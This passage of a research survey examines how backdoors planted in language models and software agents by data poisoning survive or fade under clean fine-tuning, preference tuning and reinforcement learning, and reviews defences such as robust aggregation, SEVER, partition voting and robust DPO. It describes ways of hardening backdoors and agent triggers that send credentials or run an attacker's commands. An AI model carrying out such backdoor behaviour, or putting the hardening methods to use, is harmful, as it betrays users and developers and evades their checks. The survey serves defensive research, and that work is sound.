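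The gap between the two attacks may be partly due to when the researchers measured them. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues counted commands after three further stages of clean training. Hu and colleagues couldn't get a useful measurement much earlier, because a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. When 250 documents had no effect, the model may never have learned the association, or may have learned it and then lost it.

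## Does further training remove a backdoor or only hide it?

Ordinary further training usually weakens a backdoor and sometimes cuts its attack success rate almost to zero, but developers can't rely on it. In one 2026 experiment, fine-tuning on clean data left an ordinary backdoor working 20 per cent of the time and a hardened version working 74 per cent of the time. A rate near zero is also hard to interpret, because the backdoor may be gone or only dormant.

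### What one clean step does to a backdoor

Suppose a developer takes one gradient step on clean data. Let *b* be the gradient of the backdoor loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the attacker's response when the trigger is present. Let *c* be the gradient of the loss on the clean data. The step moves the parameters by −*ηc*, so to a first approximation

change in backdoor loss ≈ −*η*(*b* · *c*).

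The dot product *b* · *c* multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is negative, a training step on clean data raises the backdoor loss and so weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step doesn't change the backdoor, and if it is positive, the step strengthens it.

The small spam filter can illustrate all three cases. Suppose an attacker has trained it to classify a message advertising pills as legitimate when the message contains a made-up word. The filter gives such a message a spam probability of 0.1, so the gradient of the backdoor loss is 0.1 for both the weight of "pills" and the weight of the made-up word.

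Now the filter learns from a correctly labelled spam message that contains "pills" and gets a spam probability of 0.6. Its gradient is −0.4 for "pills" and zero for the made-up word, so the dot product is −0.04. With *η* = 0.1, the backdoor loss rises by about 0.004. A genuine pharmacy message that contains "pills" and also gets 0.6 has a dot product of +0.06, so learning from it strengthens the backdoor. A message that contains neither word has no effect on the backdoor.

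The backdoor therefore erodes only through words that triggered messages share with ordinary ones, and the erosion slows as the filter improves. Once the filter gives ordinary pill spam a 0.99 probability of being spam, the gradient is only −0.01, and each step erodes the backdoor a fortieth as much as before. In a strongly convex model, clean training would still eventually remove the damage, but there is no such guarantee for language models.

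### Gradient similarity in small language models

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested whether a backdoor lasts longer when its gradients point in a similar direction to those of clean training. They planted backdoors that made sentiment classifiers with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters decline to answer when a trigger was present. One trigger was an ordinary string of rare tokens. The other, which they call P-Trojan, was chosen to align the backdoor and clean gradients, as measured by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

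Both backdoors initially worked every time. After fine-tuning on clean data for the same task, the ordinary trigger (similarity 0.20) worked 70 per cent of the time, while P-Trojan (similarity 0.60) still worked every time.

This result only partly fits the gradient account. Because the similarity of 0.20 is positive, clean training should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor under the formula, yet the backdoor's success rate fell by 30 points. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues measured gradients at the token embeddings produced by the model's final layer, while the formula needs gradients over the parameters, which can give a different result. For the weights of a single linear layer, the dot product of two records' gradients equals the dot product of their output gradients multiplied by the dot product of their inputs, so it can be small or negative even when the output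 gradients are similar.

Two triggers are also too few to establish a relationship, though a control experiment adds a little evidence. Cui and colleagues optimised a third trigger to lower the backdoor loss, ignoring gradient similarity. After the clean fine-tuning and further training on mathematics and coding, this trigger worked 15 to 29 per cent of the time in the three models, compared with 99 or 100 per cent for P-Trojan. Optimising the trigger was therefore not enough to make the backdoor last.

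Developers can also protect a backdoor by accident. When Cui and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding alone, P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67 per cent and accuracy on the original classification task fell to 81 per cent. When they mixed in clean examples of the original task, a common way to stop a model forgetting old skills, accuracy was 88 per cent and the backdoor's success rate was 100 per cent. The formula predicts this result when the clean and backdoor gradients agree.

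### Why a small move can break a backdoor

The formula also leaves out curvature. When a model has learned a backdoor well, its parameters are near a minimum of the backdoor's loss, where the gradient *b* is close to zero, so the dot product is small whatever the clean data are. Whether the backdoor survives then depends on how steeply its loss rises around the minimum. Suppose the loss rises as ½*κd*², where *d* is how far the parameters move and *κ* is the curvature, and the backdoor fails once its loss reaches 0.5. It then fails after a move of 1 if the curvature is 1, but after a move of only 0.1 if the curvature is 100.

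Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Broadening the Backdoor Basin* that many backdoors collapse because conventional poisoning leaves a model in a narrow basin, a small region of parameter values where the backdoor loss is low. They shifted the parameters of backdoored models by controlled amounts in two directions and measured this loss. It rose steeply at the edges of the basin, so even the modest drift caused by clean fine-tuning could move a model out of it.

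They then planted backdoors in a way that made the basin wider. These backdoors kept a high success rate after clean fine-tuning on sentiment analysis, mathematics or general instructions, in three models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. This is better evidence than the measurements of the basin, because widening it changed the suspected cause and had the predicted effect, while the measurements covered only two directions in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions. An earlier paper, *Flatness-Aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024), had likewise found that fine-tuning defences can easily push a poisoned model out of the region where its backdoor works.

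Curvature may also explain the puzzle in P-Trojan's results. Cui and colleagues proved an upper limit on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning. One term lowers this limit in proportion to the gradient similarity times the distance the model's parameters move, and another raises it with the square of that distance. The limit rules out an increase in the backdoor loss only up to a certain distance, which is three times as long at a similarity of 0.60 as at 0.20. Beyond that distance, clean training can weaken a backdoor even if the gradients agree. Cui and colleagues say that perfectly aligned gradients would keep the loss from rising, but their formula supports this only for small enough updates.

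### From Sleeper Agents to poisoned pretraining

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into language models, then gave the models safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. It adds that the adversarial training may have taught models to recognise the trigger better.

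That experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it was unclear whether a real attacker would have the access it assumed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that the poisoning happened after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text for models with about 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into chatbots with clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They tested four attacks separately, and three still had a measurable effect after the chatbot training.

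The most successful attack made models produce gibberish after a trigger, for up to 100 per cent of prompts. It still worked when only 0.001 per cent of the pretraining text was poisoned. A second attack made models repeat their confidential instructions. In models with more than a billion parameters, it extracted more text than a handwritten extraction prompt did from clean models. The third had no trigger and taught false or biased comparisons. One 7-billion-parameter model said that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

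The fourth attack failed to make the models obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent sign that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones. But the trigger often made the answers degenerate into incoherent text, so the models had kept some association with it. The researchers suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour, since these were trained on only about 5 per cent of the full dataset.

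A "measurable" effect means only that the poisoned chatbot differed from a clean one. It doesn't show how much of the original effect survived. Most of these attacks are hard to measure before chat training, because a freshly pretrained model doesn't yet behave like a chatbot. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an attack that faded during clean training from one that the model never learned properly. Souly and colleagues could measure their language-switching backdoor from the start, and they saw it decay slowly under continued clean pretraining.

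### What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did to software agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (October 2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three models that work as software engineers and measured it before and after clean training. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the agent tried to send a file of credentials to the attacker. In this scenario the attacker supplies the whole model and a developer adapts it, so the attacker has more control than someone who only adds records to a dataset.

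The backdoor worked every time at first. The developer's fine-tuning, 3,000 updates on clean examples of software work, cut its success rate to 20 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7 per cent in the 30-billion-parameter model. After reinforcement learning on clean programming tasks, the rates were 20 and 8 per cent. With only 100 test inputs per model, the larger model's one-point rise is too small to be meaningful.

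Even a 7 per cent success rate can be enough for an attacker who gets many chances. If the agent met the trigger in 32 different situations, and the attack had an independent 7 per cent chance of working in each, it would work at least once about 90 per cent of the time.

In some tests the success rate rose during reinforcement learning. In the largest model, it went from 6 to 12 per cent when the trigger appeared as early as possible in a task. This may be chance, since the difference is only six successes in 100. Zhan and colleagues note that *Sleeper Agents* also reported a slight rise in one case and considered both noise and improved ability as explanations.

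Reinforcement learning had much less opportunity than fine-tuning to change the model in this study, so the results don't establish that it is harmless to backdoors. Its learning rate was at most a hundredth of the one used in fine-tuning, and it ran for 150 updates instead of 3,000, so the learning rates summed over all updates were at least 2,000 times larger for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning did have some effect, since the 7-billion-parameter model went from solving 20 of 300 test tasks to 27, but a longer or more aggressive run might have done more to the backdoor.

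Zhan and colleagues also tested the gradient account, this time with gradients over the parameters. They measured a backdoor's strength as minus the logarithm of its loss, so each extra point divides the loss by about 2.7. They measured its compatibility with clean training as *b* · *c* divided by the length of *b*, which has the same sign as the dot product in the formula. They then hardened backdoors by training the models further before release to raise both quantities.

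| Model and backdoor | Strength | Compatibility | Success after fine-tuning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, ordinary | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion, hardened | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion, ordinary | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion, hardened | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion, ordinary | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion, hardened | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% | 36% |

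The ordinary backdoors all had negative compatibility and, as the formula predicts, lost most of their effect. The hardened ones had positive compatibility and lasted longer, but fine-tuning still weakened them, much as it weakened the ordinary trigger in Cui and colleagues' experiment. The two measures also don't predict how well backdoors survive in one model compared with another. The hardened backdoor in the largest model scored highest on both measures but survived half as well as the one in the 7-billion-parameter model.

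Strength and compatibility predicted a backdoor's survival better within a single model. Zhan and colleagues made many versions of one backdoored model and fine-tuned each on clean data. Among versions with almost the same compatibility, the weakest backdoors kept a success rate of 23 per cent and the strongest up to 95 per cent. Among versions with almost the same strength, more compatible backdoors generally survived better, though not always.

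To last, a backdoor also has to stay inactive on ordinary inputs. Two of the variants Zhan and colleagues built misbehaved on 87 and 99 per cent of inputs without the trigger, and both lost their backdoor completely during the first pass through the clean data. This is probably because every ordinary example contradicts the attacker's behaviour when the backdoor is active without its trigger. These variants also had negative compatibility, so we can't tell from this experiment which property mattered more.

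P-Trojan did less well here than in its original tests. When some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's, its success rate after fine-tuning was 52 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the ordinary backdoor and 80 per cent for the hardened one. Aligning gradients at the token embeddings may help less when the model carries out long tasks than when it labels a sentence.

Planting the backdoor in the largest model cut the number of test tasks it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer who compared it with the original model would probably notice the drop and have reason to suspect a backdoor.

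### New data erode more than repeated data

Zhan and colleagues kept fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model to see whether the remaining 20 per cent would disappear. Another 3,100 updates on the same clean examples lowered the rate only to 17 per cent. They then switched to examples the model had not seen, and after 3,100 more updates the rate was 2 per cent.

The spam filter suggests a reason. Once a model fits its clean examples well, their gradients become small, so further training on them does little to erode the backdoor. New examples produce larger gradients. Li and colleagues similarly found that image models forgot backdoors faster when the data changed more between updates. But the new examples Zhan and colleagues used were also all failed attempts at a task, whereas the original ones were successes, so novelty may not be the whole explanation. Training on failures may also have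 made the agent worse at its job, which they did not test.

### Facts may last longer than examples

By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that DPO and reinforcement learning barely weakened the backdoor in their largest model, which ran an attacker's command when it saw a company's name in a file path. The model produced the command for 92.0 per cent of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after DPO and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. It had 32 attempts at each prompt, so these rates are not comparable with Zhan and colleagues' rates for single attempts.

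The form of the poisoned text made a large difference. The results above came from documents that stated the link between the file path and the command as fact. When the documents instead contained sample conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the final rate was only 3.2 per cent.

Hu and colleagues suggest that sample conversations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations can overwrite, while the other documents teach something more like a belief. Clean fine-tuning teaches the agent how to use its tools but doesn't correct that belief. If so, the gradients from clean conversations would oppose those from the poisoned conversations, because the two kinds of conversation are so similar, but would have little effect on a fact stated in a technical document. The ordinary backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' study fit this explanation, since they came from examples of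 agent behaviour much like the developer's own data, and their gradients opposed those of clean training.

Hu and colleagues did not measure gradients. They also had no useful measurement from before fine-tuning, so the model may have quickly lost what it learned from the sample conversations, or may never have learned much from them.

Larger models kept this backdoor better, but in Zhan and colleagues' study the largest model lost slightly more of its backdoors than the smallest. *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models keep their abilities better when their parameters are changed at random. That might help a backdoor survive too, but fine-tuning does not change parameters at random, and a planted behaviour may tolerate much less change to the parameters than an ordinary skill.

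### Was the backdoor dormant, or did two doses add up?

Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference tuning deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. They fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 were refusals of harmful requests. In a small share of the refusals, they added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals, or 90 records, gave an attack success rate above 90 per cent. Clean preference tuning with either DPO or PPO then brought the rate close to zero in every model they tested.

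The backdoor came back when the preference data was also poisoned. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the refusals (about 22 records) and flipping 1 per cent of the preference pairs used for DPO gave a final attack success rate of 100 per cent. With clean DPO, the rate was zero even when 4 per cent of the refusals were poisoned. Flipping 1.5 per cent of the preference pairs after clean fine-tuning gave a rate of 92.8 per cent.

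The 22 records in the first dose had at least as much effect as flipping another 0.5 per cent of the preference pairs, which would be about 200 pairs if the researchers used the whole public dataset. Sanderson and colleagues take this as confirmation that the backdoor had been "merely deactivated".

However, the second dose was part of the same DPO run that would otherwise have removed the backdoor. The backdoor from fine-tuning was still active when that run began. The honest preference pairs worked against it and the flipped pairs reinforced it, so it may never have gone away. The two doses could simply have added up, and Sanderson and colleagues describe their effect under DPO as additive.

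With PPO, the effects of the two kinds of poisoning look less additive. In the larger models, neither poisoned fine-tuning data nor a poisoned reward model had much lasting effect alone, but together they produced a strong backdoor. This result can also be explained without a dormant backdoor. A reward model can reward only the answers that the language model gives, and a model with an active backdoor gives harmful answers from the start.

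Two other experiments come closer to testing dormancy, and both give it little support. In the first, Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between the poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO stages in a Llama model, and the original backdoor did not return. In the second, they used one trigger in the fine-tuning data and another in the preference data, then scored the answers with a clean reward model, which gives harmful answers lower scores. After DPO, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger, so the fine-tuning trigger had only a slight effect. With PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect.

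Neither result proves that the backdoor was gone. Poisoning a reward model is a weak way to revive a behaviour that the language model no longer produces, and the second experiment trained the model on a different trigger from the original. A direct test would take a model whose backdoor had disappeared after clean DPO and a model that had never been poisoned, then fine-tune both on the same few poisoned records with the original trigger. If the first model learned the backdoor from far fewer records, the original backdoor would have been dormant. Sanderson and colleagues did not include this comparison in any of the three training sequences they studied.

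### Backdoors that a test can miss

A test can also miss a backdoor because the model cannot yet carry it out. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor emerged only during fine-tuning on clean data. A developer who had tested the pretrained model and found nothing would then have activated the backdoor through ordinary training.

Later training can also change what a trigger does. Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in an agent with 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it to add a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, as the first step of a possible repair method. This erased the original backdoor in about 56 per cent of their experiments. Where it didn't, the most common result was that the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action. Testing only for the original action would have missed this.

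Huang and colleagues also looked for traces of the backdoor inside a model after repairing it, using a technique that estimates which words each layer promotes. In the example they show, certain internet addresses had originally made the agent transfer money. After the repair, the agent behaved normally when it saw one, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted at intermediate layers. This is weak evidence that the backdoor could return, because before the repair the same kind of words had been prominent even when the agent saw a harmless address and did nothing wrong.

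## How well does robust aggregation limit the harm?

Robust aggregation combines records, model updates or votes so that a minority can't move the result far. Suppose five honest people report the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and an attacker adds two reports of −10. The mean falls from 1.0 to −2.14. The median, or middle value, is 0.9, and so is the trimmed mean, which here drops the two lowest and two highest values and averages the rest.

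The attacker still moved both results by 0.1. Neither rule depends on knowing in advance which end holds the false reports, so the trimmed mean cuts from both ends and drops the honest 1.1 and 1.2 along with the two −10s.

### How much corruption an estimate can take

Mukhoty and colleagues define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of corrupted records at which an estimate's error stays bounded. For the mean it is zero, because one false value can shift the mean by any amount. The trimmed mean above breaks down when a third report of −10 is added, because the trimming doesn't remove it and the result falls to about −1.8. The median is still 0.8 after a fourth such report but fails after a fifth, when half the reports are false. No rule is reliable in general when most records are false, because the false records could then look like the honest ones.

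A breakdown point means little without a contamination model, which specifies what the attacker may do. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) lets the attacker inspect all the honest records and replace any fraction *ε* of them. An older model by the statistician Peter Huber only lets the attacker add records. Replacement is more dangerous because the attacker can also delete the honest records that would have pulled the estimate back.

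### The error that more data can't remove

A high breakdown point guarantees that the error is bounded, but the error can still be large. Suppose honest values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 per cent of all records are false and very low. The median of all the records then has 44 per cent of the honest values below it, which puts it 0.14 below the honest median. Collecting more records does not reduce this error if 10 per cent of them are still false.

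No aggregation rule can remove the error caused by a steady fraction of poisoned data because, as in the earlier film example, two different truths can produce identical data. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) show in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that if *δ* is the corrupted fraction and *ρ*² bounds the average squared distance between two honest values, every rule has a squared error of at least *δρ*² in the worst case. At 1 per cent corruption, that is an error of at least a tenth of *ρ*. The error can be smaller for bell-shaped data, roughly proportional to *δ* itself, because extreme honest values are rare and extreme false ones stand out.

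### Combining whole gradients

Training averages gradients, so a developer can replace that average with a robust rule. Researchers mostly study this in distributed training, where many computers, called workers, each calculate a gradient from their own data and send it to a server. They call a worker Byzantine if it may send anything. Most data poisoners have less power than that, because an attacker who only supplies records can cause only gradients that some record would produce.

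| Rule | What the server uses | Result for the seven reports |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | The median for each parameter separately | 0.9 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | The trimmed mean for each parameter separately | 0.9 |
| Geometric median | The point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients | 0.9 |
| Krum | The one gradient closest to its nearest neighbours | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) |

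Every gradient pulls on the geometric median with the same strength, however far away it is, so an attacker gains nothing by sending an enormous one. Krum selects a single worker's gradient, usually an honest one, but this means it doesn't average out the noise in honest workers' gradients.

All four rules get weaker as the number of parameters grows. Suppose there are 10,000 parameters and honest gradients vary independently in each, with a standard deviation of 1. A typical honest gradient lies about 100 from the centre, since √10,000 = 100. An attacker who controls 1 per cent of the gradients can shift every parameter by 1, which places those gradients 100 from the centre, all in the same direction. Their distance from the centre looks normal, and so does every entry. The coordinate-wise median moves by only about 0.0125 per parameter, but this adds up to a distance of 1.25 over all 10,000.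 The geometric median moves by about 1. Both shifts are at least about as large as the typical variation of honest gradients in that direction.

### Filtering by the direction of greatest variance

SEVER, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues, looks for this kind of coordination. It first trains a model as usual and calculates each record's gradient at the fitted parameters. It then subtracts the average gradient from each one and finds the direction in which the remainders vary most. Each record's score is the square of how far its remainder extends in that direction. If the total of the scores is suspiciously large, SEVER removes some of the highest-scoring records and retrains, repeating the process until there are none left to remove.

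In the example above, honest gradients have a variance of 1 in every direction, but the attacker's gradients raise it to about 100 in the direction they push. To keep the variance from more than doubling, the attacker has to stay within a distance of 10 from the honest average, and 1 per cent of gradients at that distance shift the average by only 0.1. In general, an attacker who controls a fraction *ε* of the gradients can shift the average by about √*ε* standard deviations without more than doubling the variance. This matches the theorem by Diakonikolas and colleagues, in which the remaining error grows with √*ε* and doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

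With 1 per cent false records added to its training data, a spam filter trained with SEVER had an error of about 7 per cent, compared with 13 to 21 per cent for other ways of removing outliers and 3 per cent without an attack. On a drug-design dataset with 10 per cent false records, SEVER's squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 without an attack. One of the weaker alternatives limited the influence of records with a large loss. This can miss coordinated false records, which often have a smaller loss than honest ones after training because they have pulled the model towards themselves, like the high-leverage record described earlier.

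SEVER's drawback is that it needs a lot of data and computation. With too few records, noise in the honest records is enough to produce directions of high variance. Mukhoty and colleagues report that SEVER's guarantee for least squares needs more than *d*⁵ records for *d* parameters, which is more than 100,000 for ten parameters. SEVER also needs a separate gradient for every record. For a billion parameters and a million records, that is 10¹⁵ numbers, so a language model would need some compressed version of the gradients.

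### Small pushes that add up

An attacker can also keep false gradients within the ordinary noise and shift the model a little in every round. Suppose 20 per cent of many workers report gradients one standard deviation too low. About 16 per cent of honest workers report even lower ones, so no rule that uses only a single round's gradients can reject the false ones without rejecting many honest ones. The attack moves the median by 0.32 standard deviations but would move the plain average by only 0.2, so the median does worse here than no defence.

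Over many rounds, the noise in honest updates largely cancels out but the attacker's push doesn't, so the parameters drift until the honest gradient balances the push. If the loss has curvature *μ* in that direction, this happens at a distance of 0.32/*μ* from the honest optimum, so the model can drift very far where the loss is nearly flat.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule that ignores which worker sent what in earlier rounds, as all four rules in the table do, leaves such an error however long training lasts. Their remedy has two parts. First, each worker sends a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, instead of its latest gradient. If the average gives each new gradient a weight of 1 per cent, the standard deviation of the noise from honest workers falls to about 7 per cent of its former value. An attacker who keeps pushing by one old standard deviation is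 then about 14 new standard deviations from the honest workers' average, and has to cut the push to about a fourteenth to blend in again.

Second, the server uses centred clipping. It subtracts the previous round's result from each worker's average, shortens any difference longer than a limit *τ* to length *τ*, and adds the mean of these differences to the previous result. Five attackers among 25 workers can then shift the result by at most *τ*/5 per round.

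With both parts, the guaranteed error goes to zero as training continues, even though the attackers remain a fixed share of the workers. This is consistent with the limit of *δρ*² above, because momentum makes *ρ*, the spread among honest workers, shrink over time. In tests on small colour photographs with 25 workers, centred clipping with momentum came close to the accuracy of training without attackers, and did best in almost all the experiments. The proof is much weaker than the test results, since it covers at most 10 per cent attackers and multiplies *δρ*² by 4,000, a constant that the researchers didn't try to reduce.

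The method also requires knowing who sent each contribution. If a different set of workers can misbehave in each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance. A service with verified accounts could register the people who give feedback, but crawled web pages have no fixed senders whose history the developer could average. The proof also assumes that honest workers differ only through noise, and momentum does not reduce lasting differences between people.

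### What happens to unusual honest records

A rule that discards outliers also discards honest people who are unlike the majority. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this in an experiment with no attacker. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with half the images in one class, a quarter in the next, and so on. The 16 workers each computed gradients from one image at a time, and in most rounds the majority of gradients came from the two most common classes. Networks trained with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median or Krum learned only those two classes, so their accuracy stopped at 75 per cent. Networks trained with the trimmed mean or centred clipping didn't have this limit.

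In the small spam filter, when a word occurs in fewer than half of the messages, most of the gradients for its weight are exactly zero, so their median is zero too. A filter trained with the median across single messages would therefore never learn a weight for "pills". Each worker can reduce the problem by averaging over a large batch before sending its gradient, but a rare word may still be missing from most batches.

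SEVER should be less likely to remove isolated unusual records, since it looks for many records that pull the model in the same direction. But legitimate records from a minority can do this too. If 1 per cent of the training text is in a language that the rest hardly uses, its gradients may line up much like an attacker's, and SEVER has no information about intent that would distinguish the two.

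### Voting among separately trained models

Certified voting gives a guarantee for each individual answer. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training records into *k* groups, train a separate model on each group, and return the answer with the most votes. A fixed formula assigns each record to a group using only the record's content, so adding a record changes one group, one model and at most one vote. If the formula used the record's position in the list instead, inserting one record near the top could move every later record to a different group.

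Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30. In the worst case, each inserted record moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. After 19 insertions the vote is still 51 to 49, so the answer can't have changed, but a twentieth could produce a tie. An altered record counts as a removal plus an insertion and may affect two groups, so the answer is guaranteed to hold for only nine alterations. If an attacker can change only labels, the developer can leave the label out of the formula that assigns records to groups, and the limit is 19 again.

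This guarantee holds for any attack, including ones not yet invented, and assumes nothing about what honest data look like. It ensures that the answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. It also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't change the answer of models trained on clean data.

The guarantees cover only a small number of poisoned examples on difficult tasks. For at least half the test images, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that the model's answer would withstand more than 500 insertions into the training data for handwritten digits, but only 20 for traffic signs and nine for small colour photographs. When the attacker could only change labels, the guarantee covered over 600 changes for digits, 176 for traffic signs and over 300 for photographs.

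More groups allow a larger guarantee, but each model then learns from less data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, estimate the largest useful number of groups as the dataset's size divided by the number of records one model needs. They also found that training more models needn't take longer if each model is made narrower. On 1.28 million images, 16 small models took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. The small models were slower to answer, taking 78 seconds for 50,000 images, compared with 14 seconds for the large one. Even a unanimous vote of 16 models certifies an answer against at most eight insertions into the dataset of 1.28 million images.

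Later versions improve on partition voting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the training groups overlap in a structured way, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting between the leading answers. If the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few records as possible, so there may not be much more to gain.

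In practice, voting may protect a model much better than the certificate guarantees. To certify an answer against the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models, a developer would need about 500 models, even if they all agreed. But if the training text is split among only 20 models, each gets 12 or 13 of those documents, and in that study even 100 were too few to plant the backdoor. If it also takes about 250 documents to backdoor a model trained on a twentieth of the text, an attacker would need roughly 5,000 to backdoor most of them.

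### Guarantees against short or recent attacks

A limit on the number of false records is of little use if an attacker can make as many as they like. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) instead limit the attack's timing, measured by how long before the end of data collection it began (earliness) and how long it lasted.

In one method, the developer trains a separate model on each month's records and uses the majority vote of the latest 24 models as the prediction. An attack that began six months ago can have changed only the six newest models, no matter how many records it supplied. If all 24 models would otherwise agree, the original prediction still wins 18 to 6. An attack that lasted six months also changes at most six models, but they could be any six in a row. If each model trains on several months of data, a short attack reaches more models, so the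 guarantee weakens. Many developers already retrain regularly, so the method can require almost no extra training.

They tested this on about 192,000 headlines from the news site HuffPost, which models had to sort into 41 categories. For a sizable share of the test headlines, an attack could not have changed the answer if it began within the last 8 to 11 months or lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The task was hard even without an attack, and a single model trained on the latest month got only 54 per cent right.

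The guarantee assumes that attackers can't forge timestamps. A web page can display any date, but a developer can record when the crawler first fetched it. The method suits short bursts like the individual spam campaigns against Gmail. It offers little protection against a permanent feed such as Poison Fountain, or against an attacker who starts early and waits.

### Corrupted preferences

People often disagree about which of two outputs is better, so a surprising judgement isn't necessarily false. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who inspects a fixed set of comparisons and changes up to a fraction *ε* of them, altering the judgements, the descriptions of the options, or both.

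Their learner fits a reward model to the fraction 1 − *ε* of the comparisons that it can explain best. It starts with a guess, drops the comparisons that are least likely under that guess, refits the model to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. False descriptions could mislead this procedure, so the learner first filters out extreme ones. In the more general versions, it then keeps a range of plausible reward models and chooses behaviour that does well even under the least favourable of them.

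Trimming distorts estimates even when the data are honest. If A beats B in 70 of 100 honest comparisons and the learner drops the least likely 10 per cent, it drops ten of B's wins and estimates A's chance of winning as 70 out of 90, or 78 per cent instead of 70.

Mandal and colleagues prove limits on how much worse the learned behaviour can be than the best available. If the comparisons cover all kinds of situation well, the limit grows almost in proportion to *ε*. Under weaker assumptions about coverage, it grows with √*ε* or *ε*^(1/4). At 1 per cent corruption these factors are about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3, before multiplying by others that grow with the number of features and the length of the task. As in the bandit problems, coverage matters because trimming can't supply missing records. The proofs also assume that rewards and the effects of actions are linear in known features, which isn't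 true of a language model.

### Flipped labels under DPO

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) presents a method for defending DPO against an attacker who flips up to *K* judgements. The method relies on the fixed gradient shift that each flip causes in the simplified model described earlier. The size of the shift depends only on how different the two answers are, so the defender can calculate it without knowing whether the judgement is honest. The hard version, Trim-K, deletes the *K* comparisons whose reversal would do the most damage, and a soft version gives them less weight.

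The guarantee for Trim-K assumes that *K* is at least the true number of flips and that training stays within a bounded region. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons, of which 50 would each shift the gradient by 2 if flipped and the rest by 0.5. An attacker with 50 flips can move the average gradient by up to 0.1. After Trim-K deletes the 50 most dangerous comparisons, the attacker can move it by only 50 × 0.5/950, or about 0.026. But deleting honest comparisons also moves the gradient, by up to 0.125 according to the paper's general formula. The total bound of 0.151 is worse than the 0.1 without a defence. Under that formula the bound with trimming can never be the better of the two, so the guarantee limits the damage but doesn't prove that trimming helps.

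The experiments show that it can. The researchers trained simple models on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and flipped 30 per cent of the labels. A fixed text encoder turned each answer into 384 numbers. The table gives the distance between each model's choices and those of a model trained by plain DPO on clean data, so lower is better. The penalty discourages parameters from moving far from their starting point.

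| Method | Random flips | Most damaging comparisons flipped | Flips aimed at a chosen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons it deletes. When the attacker chose flips to steer the model towards a target, Trim-K deleted only 42 per cent of them and did worse than no defence. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement there, and trimming added a little. An existing method for coping with changes in the data did slightly better still, at 0.103. The correction for random noise was the best defence against random flips but the worst against targeted ones.

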